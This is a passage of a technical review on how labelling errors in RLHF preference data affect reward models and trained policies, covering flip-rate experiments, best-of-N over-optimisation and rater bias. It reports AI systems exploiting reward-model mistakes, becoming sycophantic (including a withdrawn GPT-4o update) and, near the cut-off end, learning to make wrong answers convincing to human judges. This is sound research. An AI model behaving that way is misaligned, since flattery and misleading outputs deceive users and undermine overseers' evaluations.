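Estimates of the existing error rate in HH-RLHF, the chatbot dataset discussed above, start at about 10 to 15% and go considerably higher. If the existing rate is 15%, flipping 30% of the labels at random brings the total to 36%. If it is 24.5%, the total is about 40%. The total error rate in an experiment that reports "30% noise" on this dataset is therefore well above 30%.

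### Accuracy when researchers flip the labels

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output that raters chose. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance stays the same until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped.

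Their own figures are less reassuring. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. These percentages understate the loss because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Suppose a reward model's best accuracy is 70%. Keeping 79% of that leaves it at about 55%, so it has lost nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95% leaves it at 66.5%, a loss of less than a fifth of that advantage.

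The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. On that dataset, models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters kept 89% and 90% of their accuracy. Size alone evidently did not preserve accuracy here, although all these models are old and small by current standards.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with graded labels. Raters had judged each pair of responses on a seven-point scale, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". The researchers replaced some of these labels with random points on the scale, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, benchmarks of response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

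A random replacement isn't the same as a flip. Three of the seven points favour the right output, three favour the wrong one, and one is a tie. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses only about 11% of them. Since random labels point in neither direction on average, the effect on the direction of the labels matches a flip rate of half the replacement rate, as in the second column:

| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
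|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The fall from 0.843 to 0.804 may be partly chance. In a separate test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down the scale by one point, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. RewardBench scores ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 with no clear trend, and the model trained with every label shifted scored highest. This setup can therefore produce a difference of about 0.04 without much real damage. The losses at 50% and 75% are larger and appear on both benchmarks.

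Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% contradicted the gold reward model. The benefit of additional labels still followed nearly the same curve as with error-free labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The researchers suggest that when labels are noisy, more of them are needed before the errors average out.

The researchers drew each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, so most of the errors fell on near-ties and hardly any on clear pairs. The reward model's loss already assumes errors of this kind, so they don't shrink the fitted gaps at all. The result therefore doesn't show that reward models can tolerate a 33.6% flip rate in general. These errors also carry information, because the share of raters who choose the worse output indicates how close the pair is. If every label were correct, the loss would keep pushing every gap up, even past its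 true size.

### Why reward models look both robust and fragile

Wu measured accuracy and reward gaps in the same experiment. He trained two reward models on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, after randomly reversing 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels. One was DeBERTa, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion. He repeated each condition with several random seeds and tested every model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

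The average gap between the chosen and the rejected response halved when 16% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and when 33% were reversed for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% reversed labels, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

The two measures diverge because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Below a flip rate of 50%, random flips don't change the order that the labels imply. They only make it harder to learn from a limited number of labels, and 160,800 pairs is a lot. The gap measures the strength of the preference, and even a low flip rate reduces it. The reward model will therefore look more robust in a study that reports accuracy than in one that reports the gap.

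The measure that matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N uses only their order, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between them.

Shen and colleagues saw the same shrinkage in their models' predicted probabilities. As they flipped more labels, the predicted chance that the better response would win moved towards 50%, most quickly on HH-RLHF and a dataset of chatbot comparisons called LMSYS. They take this as a sign that HH-RLHF may have contained more errors to begin with. Wu's figures are also consistent with the shrinkage. Without added errors, 39% of DeBERTa's predictions were both correct and highly confident, but with half the labels reversed, almost none were. Highly confident wrong predictions did not become more common.

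Random error can mislead a developer by reducing a reward model's calibration error, the difference between its confidence and its actual accuracy. In one test by Shen and colleagues, flipping 30% of the labels reduced calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. The model had been overconfident, and the flips made it less confident. But a model that assigns 50% to every pair has a calibration error of zero and is useless, so better calibration after a change of raters doesn't necessarily mean the model has improved.

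The formula fits DeBERTa's result better than Gemma's. If a reward model fits its labels exactly, small reward gaps halve when 25% of labels are flipped, and large gaps halve at lower rates, so DeBERTa's 16% is plausible. Gemma's 33% is higher than the formula allows for a gap of any size. Wu suggests that larger models resist errors better, but his two models also differ in architecture and learning rate. In the results from Shen's team, the 7-billion-parameter model kept the least accuracy on the same dataset, which doesn't support a simple effect of size either.

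Accuracy may also understate the damage. DeBERTa's accuracy with unaltered labels was about 67%, only about 17 points above chance, and reversing 30% of the labels removed 4.5 of those points, about a quarter. The test labels also contain errors. If 15% of them are wrong, independently of the reward model's own mistakes, a perfect reward model would score 85%, and each one-point drop in measured accuracy corresponds to a drop of about 1.4 points in true accuracy.

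Many rankings can also change even when accuracy barely does. With 10% of the training labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of all pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Two training runs on identical labels would probably also disagree on some pairs, so the reversed labels may not account for all the changed rankings.

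A developer could detect reversed labels by comparing the suspect reward model with one trained on clean labels. In Wu's tests, a standard statistical comparison of the two models' answers detected the errors 64% of the time when 10% of labels were reversed, and every time when 20% were. But a developer who had clean labels would already be using them to train the reward model.

### Scores that follow length

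As the labels become less informative, other influences on the score matter more. In Wu's DeBERTa models, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% of labels reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed. With 50% reversed, the scores were almost identical, but their rank correlation with length was still 0.39.

Wu describes this last model as producing scores "ordered by length, not random scores". That is a little strong, since a rank correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the ranking unexplained. The result is still notable because the reversals were random and did not favour long responses, so the preference for length must have come from somewhere else, such as the pretrained model or the training process. Random labelling errors can therefore leave a systematic error in the reward model, which a developer wouldn't find by examining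 the raters' mistakes.

### Errors on close pairs and on clear pairs

Real raters don't err equally often on every pair, so Wu also concentrated the errors. He reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps in one condition and the 30% with the largest in another. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently after errors on close pairs, 23% after errors on clear pairs, and 20% after the same number of errors spread at random.

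This seems to contradict the earlier point that errors on near-ties do little harm. Part of the explanation is that Wu reversed every label in the group. Confused raters would have guessed, and guessing on 30% of the pairs gives an error rate of 15% and leaves those labels with no information. Reversing them all teaches the reward model the opposite of what the raters chose. The labels used by Aouad and colleagues had more errors overall, also mostly on close pairs, but the better output still had at least an even chance of being chosen on every pair, and training kept improving with more labels.

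The close pairs in this experiment also can't all have been near-ties in quality. If the responses had been equally good by the true reward, raters' labels would have been random, and reversing them would have changed nothing. Reversing them did do damage, so they contained real information. A small gap in a reward model's scores may only mean that the model can't yet tell which response is better, for example because the difference is a factual detail, and errors on such pairs are harmful.

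Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. The loss function partly supports this, since a correct label changes the gap between two responses' scores less when the gap is already wide. But a wrong label on a clear pair changes the gap more than any other label does, so the loss alone doesn't explain why reversing the clear pairs had so little effect. The result comes from one dataset and one error rate, and it needs repeating before developers base their quality checks on it.

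### Estimating the flip rate and finding the flips

Developers can estimate a flip rate from the labels. If the more popular output wins only about 95% of the labels on even the clearest pairs, the flip rate is probably around 5%. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) allowed for reversed labels in their model of experts' preferences between crystal structures, and estimated that about 5% of 3,504 labels were reversed.

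Like the agreement formula, this estimate leaves out mistakes that raters share. The experts in this study disagreed with a standard numerical score in 21% of their votes, about four times the estimated flip rate. Ten of them also judged the same 200 pairs. In 44 of the 45 pairings of these experts, the two disagreed less than they would have if the score had been correct and each had erred independently. Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts used a criterion missing from the score, but a mistake common to all of the experts would have produced the same pattern.

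The method also relies on raters being right more often than wrong. A 30% flip rate on one ranking produces the same labels as a 70% flip rate on the opposite ranking, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which ranking is correct.

Finding the individual flips is much harder. Luo and colleagues prove that no method can reliably identify them among close pairs with one label each, even if the true gaps are known. Suppose the flip rate is 20% and a label favours the worse output. If the true gap is 5, there is a 97% chance that the label is a flip. At a gap of 2.2 the chance is 69%, so a developer who discarded every such label would lose three genuine choices for every seven flips. At a gap of 0.2 the chance is only 23%, because attentive raters choose the worse output of a near-tie almost half the time. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n labels would require gaps of around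 log n. For 100,000 labels that is about 11.5, a gap at which an attentive rater would choose the worse output about once in 100,000 comparisons.

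## What random error does to the trained policy

With enough labels, random labeling errors shrink the differences between a reward model's scores but don't change how it ranks outputs, so a policy trained on those scores may perform almost as well. Several experiments with language models are consistent with this. Simulated robots have done much worse, and some failed at their task when only 20% of the labels were wrong.

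### Simulated robots

The early evidence comes from control tasks. *B-Pref* compared two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on four such tasks. In two, a robot had to walk, on two legs or on four. In the other two, a robot arm had to press a button or sweep a ball into a hole. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method that Christiano's team used. PEBBLE lets the robot explore without feedback at first, then stores all its experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both algorithms learned well from teachers that gave only correct labels or ties, but they often did poorly with the noisily rational teacher and with the mistaken teacher, which flips 10% of labels.

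Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, measured PEBBLE's performance at higher flip rates, without any correction for the errors:

| Task | Labels | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker (two legs) | 500 | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped (four legs) | 2,000 | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button-press | 10,000 | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

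The scores for the walking robots are true reward per episode, with a maximum of about 1,000. The other two rows give success rates. The error-free results come from separate runs, presumably with the same number of labels. Each figure is an average of five runs, which varied widely. At a 10% flip rate, Hammer's success rate had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

Cheng and colleagues write that a 10% error rate can degrade performance dramatically. At that rate, Quadruped lost more than half its score and Walker lost about 15%. Button-press hardly changed at 10% but collapsed at 20%, so a test at one low error rate can miss a sharp drop just above it.

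Algorithms that learn more from each label can also lose more performance when labels are wrong. MRN, designed to need fewer labels than PEBBLE, succeeded at the Hammer task 67% of the time with error-free labels, compared with 37% for PEBBLE. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 30%, MRN's success rate was 6% and PEBBLE's was 26%. The researchers supplied more labels at the higher flip rates, so these averages understate the effect of the errors on both algorithms.

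### Why a few wrong labels do so much damage

One reason is that robots often learn from very few labels. A flip rate of ε multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², so Walker's 500 labels are worth about 320 error-free ones at a 10% flip rate, 180 at 20% and 80 at 30%.

On Button-press, Cheng and colleagues doubled the labels from 10,000 to 20,000 at a 20% flip rate, and the arm's success rate rose only from 22% to 26%. By the same formula, those 20,000 labels were equivalent to 7,200 error-free ones. The 10,000 labels at a 10% flip rate were equivalent to only 6,400, yet the arm succeeded 93% of the time, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the low success rate at 20%. On Walker, the same doubling raised the score from 490 to 656, still below the 749 at a 10% flip rate.

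The rest of the explanation is probably how these systems collect labels. Training alternates between the robot practising against the current reward model and raters judging clips of what it did. Suppose some early flipped labels lead the reward model to give high reward for hovering beside the button. The arm practises hovering, so most of the next clips show hovering, and raters rarely see a button press to prefer. Their labels may all be correct and still only rank one way of hovering above another. With a fixed dataset of text comparisons, a wrong label can't change which pairs the raters see next.

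Scoring mistakes also add up over time. A robot's algorithm chooses actions by their long-term value, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor for every step of delay. If the reward model overrates every step of some behaviour by 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the algorithm overrates its long-term value by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. Cheng and colleagues give an upper limit on this kind of error of δ / (1 − γδ), where δ is the reward model's average error and γ is the discount factor. In this example their limit is about 0.11, far below the actual error of 10, so it can't hold in general.

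In experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 30% of labels flipped, the Walker and Quadruped agents lost much of what they had learned during exploration once they began training on the reward model. The researchers attribute the drop to the reward model's errors, which had carried over into the value estimates and so gave the policy a poor training signal.

Robots also lack a safeguard that language models usually have. A language model can already write fluent text before preference training, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy keeps it close to that behaviour. PEBBLE's robot starts with little more than varied movement, and nothing keeps it near a competent policy if the reward model is wrong.

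### Error rates from real novices

Cheng and colleagues also collected labels from five students with no background in robotics. They told the students only that the goal was to train a one-legged robot to do backflips, and each student labelled 100 pairs of clips per algorithm. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. The robot did much better when trained with RIME, the researchers' own algorithm for coping with wrong labels, than with PEBBLE, and it learned to do several backflips in a row.

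That success would be surprising if 40% of the labels had been flipped at random, because at that rate 100 labels are worth only about four error-free ones. More likely, many of the contradictions were near-ties, or the students disagreed with the experts' formula about what makes a good backflip. An error rate measured from real raters can therefore make their labels look much less useful than they are, and a simulation that randomly flips labels at the same rate would underestimate their value.

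### The curve for language models

Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how performance changes across the whole range of error rates. Their policy was T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, and their gold reward model was a version of T5 with 11 billion. They tested two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering users in a helpful way. For each task, they proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the policy on example responses, which gave them the starting policy.
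2. The simulated labellers described earlier chose between pairs of the starting policy's responses, at error rates from 5 to 50%.
3. They trained the policy on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO).
4. They compared the trained policy's responses to new prompts with the starting policy's, and the gold reward model picked the winners.

The result is a win rate, where 50% means that training made no difference. The researchers repeated each experiment five to ten times.

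| Error rate | Effect on the win rate |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Ten more points of error cost less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | Ten more points of error cost 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | Still above 50%, so training helps |
| 50% | Below 50%, so training does harm |

The number of labels helps to explain this shape. The Reddit dataset has about 93,000 training entries, which would give about 370,000 pairs at four per prompt. With random flips, those pairs carry about as much information as 60,000 error-free pairs at an error rate of 30%, 15,000 at 40% and 3,700 at 45%. A policy can learn the main preferences from 60,000 pairs almost as well as from 370,000, so the first errors do little harm. Between 40 and 50%, the remaining information falls to zero. At 50%, the policy can only fit noise in the labels, which moves it away from the starting policy without improving it.

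According to the paper's abstract, ten more points of error can lower the win rate by 30 points. This is true only at the steep end of the curve. A developer who cuts the error rate from 25% to 15% should expect the win rate to rise by less than 10 points.

Random, stochastic and Gaussian labellers did about the same harm at the same error rate. This is unexpected, since the stochastic and Gaussian labellers make most of their mistakes on near-ties, where a wrong choice loses little reward. Random flips may still have led to more serious failures, but a win rate wouldn't show this because a slightly worse summary and a disastrous one each count as one loss.

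### Does the curve hold for other models?

Two later papers tested DPO at several flip rates as a baseline for their own corrected methods. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, flipped labels at random in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons about safety. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, used UltraFeedback, a general dataset, and HH_Golden, which has a much larger difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. Their flips depended on features of the responses, so they weren't purely random. The figures below are for ordinary DPO, in per cent:

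| Model and dataset | Measure | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-2.8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Win rate | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | – |
| Pythia-2.8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Unsafe responses | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 | – |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | Win rate | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | Win rate | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Win rate | – | – | 62.9 | – | 56.1 |
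| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Win rate | – | – | 45.8 | – | 35.4 |

The first two rows are the closest test of the curve, because the flips were random. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered the win rate by only 2.4 points, but that was more than half of the gain from training, since the model scored 40.2% before training. The share of responses that MD-Judge classified as unsafe was 73.3% before training. DPO without the added flips lowered it by 16 points, and DPO with 30% of labels flipped lowered it by 4. So even when the curve is shallow, label errors can remove most of the benefit of training. These flips were also added to any errors already in the dataset, whereas the T5 experiment started from labels that agreed perfectly with its gold reward model.

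The UltraFeedback results for Pythia-1B don't follow the curve. The win rate fell until the error rate reached 20%, then rose by more than chance would explain with 1,000 test prompts, even though the policy's accuracy at telling good test responses from bad ones fell steadily, from 68% to 52%. Training may have changed the responses in some way that the judge, DeepSeek-V3, rated more highly, whether or not the labels were right.

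On HH_Golden, the win rate fell from 87% to 34% with only 10% of labels flipped. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the large difference between the chosen and rejected responses, which leads DPO to overfit. In such a dataset, the wrong labels fall on easy pairs, where they change a DPO policy the most. The method of flipping probably contributed too. The program gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as length, then flipped every pair whose probability was above 80%. Every pair of a certain kind therefore had the wrong label, so the policy could learn a consistent error. The T5 curve can't be used to predict the effect of errors like these.

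The larger models fit the curve better. When the error rate rose by 20 percentage points, Llama's win rate fell by about 7 points and Mistral's by about 10. Mistral already lost to its starting policy at a 20% flip rate, but there was no error-free run to show whether the flips caused this. All of these models are small by current standards.

Long training can increase the damage from wrong labels. When Liu and colleagues ran DPO for three passes over the data, a small group of pairs came to dominate each update, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell. The most influential pairs tend to be those where the policy's ranking strongly contradicts the label. If some labels have been flipped at random, many of these pairs will be mislabelled, though the researchers didn't check how many were.

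### Rising scores without better responses

The DPO experiments can't show how a policy exploits a separate reward model, so Wu tested this with best-of-N, using the reward models trained on flipped HH-RLHF labels. He generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts with Gemma-3n-E4B, a small language model. He then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring response among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64. The reward model trained on unaltered labels served as the gold standard.

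The more labels Wu flipped, the less the gold score improved as N increased. At a 50% flip rate it didn't improve at all, so the reward model's choices were no better than random. Yet the score each reward model gave its own choice kept rising with N.

That rise was inevitable because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, even if a random number generator produced them. A developer who plots only the reward model's score will see apparent progress in every case.

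The gold standard in this test agreed with only about two thirds of the test labels. When the error-free reward model selected the responses, it was also scoring its own choices, so that curve couldn't show any failure. The test reliably measures how much of the original signal remains after the flips, but not how much people would have liked the responses.

### How selection finds the largest mistakes

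Rising scores without better responses are a form of over-optimisation, in which pushing harder on a reward model's score stops improving the true reward or begins to reduce it. The cause is easiest to see by splitting each score into two parts:

reward-model score = true score + scoring mistake

A response can reach the top because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The winner is usually some of both. The table below assumes that true scores and mistakes are independent and follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for the true scores. It shows what to expect from the best of 64 responses:

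| Typical size of mistakes (standard deviation) | Reward-model score of the winner | True score | Mistake |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 0.7 | 6.7 |

The least accurate reward model gives its winner the highest score, and nine tenths of that score is a mistake.

Random label flips make this ratio worse because they shrink the part of the score that reflects true quality, while the mistakes from fitting a limited number of labels remain. More labels reduce these mistakes but in practice never eliminate them. At a 50% flip rate, the score reflects only these mistakes, so training can select for nothing else.

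In the table, a larger N still improves the true score, but more slowly. The true score falls, as it did in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, only if the reward model makes rare but very large mistakes, or makes bigger mistakes on unusual responses. Suppose one response in 50 is nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else. The user then has an 8% chance of receiving nonsense with N = 4 and a 73% chance with N = 64. The average response would improve with moderate selection, then become much worse as N grew.

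Reinforcement learning has the same problem with the weight β. With β = 1, the accurate summary of the annual report should become nine times as likely as the other, but flipping a quarter of the labels reduces this ratio to 2.3. The developer could restore the ratio to nine by lowering β to about 0.39, but this would also amplify the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, that response would become 13 times as likely as it should be relative to others, up from 2.7 times at β = 1. Random error therefore makes the developer choose between a policy that learns too little and one that learns more of the reward model's mistakes.

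### How an engineer would notice

The clearest sign that further optimisation is favouring responses the reward model wrongly scores highly is that the reward model's scores keep rising while independent ratings of the same responses level off or fall. Both are plotted against N, for best-of-N sampling, or against the policy's distance from the starting policy. The independent ratings come from a person or model that had no part in training the reward model.

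Accuracy on held-out preference pairs is a weaker check, since it barely changed in the reward models that Wu trained at low flip rates. With 10% of labels flipped on HH_Golden, the policy of Xu and colleagues still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly, even though it was already losing two thirds of comparisons with its starting policy. Ranking other models' responses is a different task from writing good ones. Held-out pairs also cover only behaviour that raters saw earlier, and optimisation pushes a policy towards behaviour they didn't see.

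In the more informative check, the engineer generates responses to held-out prompts from both the starting policy and the trained policy, then asks careful raters which response to each prompt is better, without telling them which policy produced it. If these raters err at random 20% of the time, about 1,100 comparisons are enough to tell a true win rate of 55% from an even split. Repeating the comparison at several stages of training, or several values of N, shows where the true gain stops.

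Another test needs no clean labels, so engineers can run it more often. The engineer splits the preference labels in half and trains a reward model on each half, then uses one model to select the best of N responses and the other to score the selected response. Random flips in the two halves are independent, so the mistakes they cause in one model mostly don't carry over to the other. If the first model's score rises with N and the second's doesn't, the apparent gain is probably noise. The test can't detect a mistake that both models share, such as the tendency to score by length that Wu found.

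For a robot, the equivalent is to plot predicted reward beside the robot's task completion rate. Where no program can measure success, an expert can watch a sample of recent clips. Predicted reward may rise while an arm hovers beside the button, but a few minutes of video will show that the arm never presses it.

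## Systematic error and how training magnifies it

Randomly flipped labels shrink the differences between a reward model's scores but don't change their order. Systematic errors can reverse that order, and training then pushes the policy towards the wrong outputs. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the extra labels contain the same error.

### Why more labels don't help

Summary A of the annual report has the right profit figure and deserves a score 2.2 points higher than summary B, which reads more smoothly. Suppose the raters have no time to check figures, and the smooth writing impresses them so much that they score B 3 points too high. The gap they see is then 2.2 − 3 = −0.8, and 69% of them choose B. A majority of ten raters might still pick A by luck, but a majority of 10,000 will almost certainly pick B.

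Nothing in the labels identifies those 3 points as a mistake, so the reward model learns them as part of what people want:

fitted score = true score + raters' bonus for the feature

A bonus of this kind reverses raters' preference in every pair where the true gap is smaller than the bonus. Where the true gap is larger, raters still favor the better output, but they choose it less often than they would without the bonus. With a bonus of 1 for smooth writing, summary A would stay ahead by 1.2.

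A low overall error rate can hide systematic error. If only 5% of pairs contain a fluent false answer and a clumsy correct one, and raters get 69% of those wrong, the mistakes add about 3.5 percentage points to the error rate. Random errors at that rate would do little harm to a language model. But the share of fluent false answers can rise above 5% once training starts, because the policy can produce more of them if the reward model favours them.

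### How a trait spreads through the policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a trait spreads and how far. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief the user expressed or implied, but their main theorem applies to any trait of a response.

The theorem starts from the exact solution to the standard training objective, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(pressure × score), where pressure is 1/β. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the pressure itself.) Let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that have the trait. Let m₁ be the average of e^(pressure × score) among those responses, and m₀ the same average among the rest. Then

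new share = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

The trait spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀, which happens when responses with the trait are over-represented among the starting policy's high-scoring responses. A correlation between flattery and high scores is enough for flattery to spread, even if the reward model has no concept of flattery.

Suppose half of the starting responses flatter the user, and every flattering response scores 0.4 higher than every other response. At a pressure of 1, the flattering responses gain a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, and their share rises to 60%. At a pressure of 5 the factor is e^2, or about 7.4, and the share rises to 88%. The same gap of 0.4 has different effects on rarer traits:

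| Starting share | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 36% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears if the starting policy is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes, because it then hardly ever flatters. The bottom row supports this at low pressure. But at a pressure of 10, even a trait that starts out in one response in a hundred ends up in more than a third of responses.

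Best-of-N sampling spreads traits in a similar way, although only the order of the scores matters. In the example, the reward model selects a flattering response whenever at least one of the N samples is flattering. With N = 4, that happens 94% of the time, whether the gap is 0.4 or 0.04.

When a few responses score very high, average scores can mislead about which kind of response training will favor. Suppose every honest response scores 1, while flattering responses score 0 except for one in a hundred, which scores 3, so that flattering responses average only 0.03. Starting from an even split, the share of flattering responses falls to 30% at a pressure of 1 but rises to 80% at a pressure of 3, almost all of them the rare, high-scoring kind. This reverses an example in the paper's appendix, in which rare honest responses eventually predominate. A developer who tests for flattery only after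 light training could therefore conclude that training reduces it.

### How biased raters have to be

Because the reward model's scores come from raters, Shapira and colleagues also asked how biased raters must be for the model to favour agreement. Only mixed pairs matter, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. The bias is measured as the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing response, averaged over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly and there are unlimited labels, this average equals the mean score of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones.

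A gap of 0.4 requires very little bias, since it corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing response 60% of the time. A policy trained at a pressure of 1 reproduces that 60 to 40 split, while a pressure of 5 widens it to 88 to 12.

The condition uses the average log-odds, which can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses each have a 60% chance of being chosen, and the other 10% are absurd and have a 1% chance. The average log-odds is then about −0.09, even though agreement wins 54% of comparisons. By the theorem, light training should reduce sycophancy in this case, but it does so only at pressures below about 0.1. At a pressure of 5, 87% of responses agree with the user, because training removes the absurd ones and makes the other agreeing responses more common.

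Real raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the paper gives a margin for this. If every choice probability on mixed pairs lies between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the gap in mean scores can fall short of the raters' bias by at most 0.22, so a bias of 0.4 would still produce a reward model that favours agreement. The margin grows quickly when raters are nearly unanimous about some pairs, so the guarantee is weak for those.

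### Evidence that raters and reward models favour agreement

The best-known evidence of this bias is a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing human preference data. According to Shapira and colleagues, the study found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This shows that raters value agreement in itself. Whether they choose a false but agreeable answer over a correct one depends on how much they value agreement relative to truth.

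Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bonus. Raters may find an agreeing response kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's misconception, so agreement looks correct. If the second reason holds, reward models should be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and either added a hint of the user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. The agreeing responses had the higher average score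 on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar across the three model sizes.

These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The figure for agreement may also be inflated, because the two sets of instructions probably produced differences in tone as well as content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Some prompts contained no false belief. In one example from the paper, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

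In a second experiment, the researchers divided the prompts by which kind of response had scored higher, then applied best-of-N to a different language model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theorem predicts. This result is unsurprising because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can measure the tilt on one model's responses and use it to predict how another model will drift. It leaves open how much of the tilt came from human raters.

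The most prominent case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's explanation, as summarised by Shapira and colleagues, was that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. This fits the theory, particularly if those signals included users' ratings of answers to their own questions. But the explanation is a company's diagnosis of its own product and involved no controlled comparison, so we can't tell from it how much of the change came from bias in the feedback.

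### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the scores that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from every response that agrees with it:

λ = log(m₁ / m₀) / pressure, or zero if that is negative

In the example with a gap of 0.4 and a pressure of 5, m₁/m₀ is e^2, so λ = 2/5 = 0.4. The penalty cancels the raters' bonus, and the share of flattering responses stays at 50%. The resulting policy is the closest one to what training would otherwise have produced, among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting policy. The penalty does not reduce sycophancy that was there before training.

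The derivation assumes that a program can detect when a response agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. If the developer also penalised agreement with true beliefs, the policy would be trained to contradict people who are right. The researchers expect any practical detector to make mistakes that the policy could learn to exploit, for instance by using selective framing to endorse a claim without stating agreement. They did not test the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but it is still unknown whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

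### Wrong answers that convince raters

Agreement is only one way to please a rater. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing in general. They used two tasks on which they could check the true answer:

- **Reading.** A model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One version trained on a reward model fitted to judgements of such arguments, and another on a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences.
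- **Programming.** A model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. Its reward was a check on whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this after seeing people judge programs by writing two or three simple tests of their own.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. Correct judgements earned them more money.

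Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed the judgements considerably:

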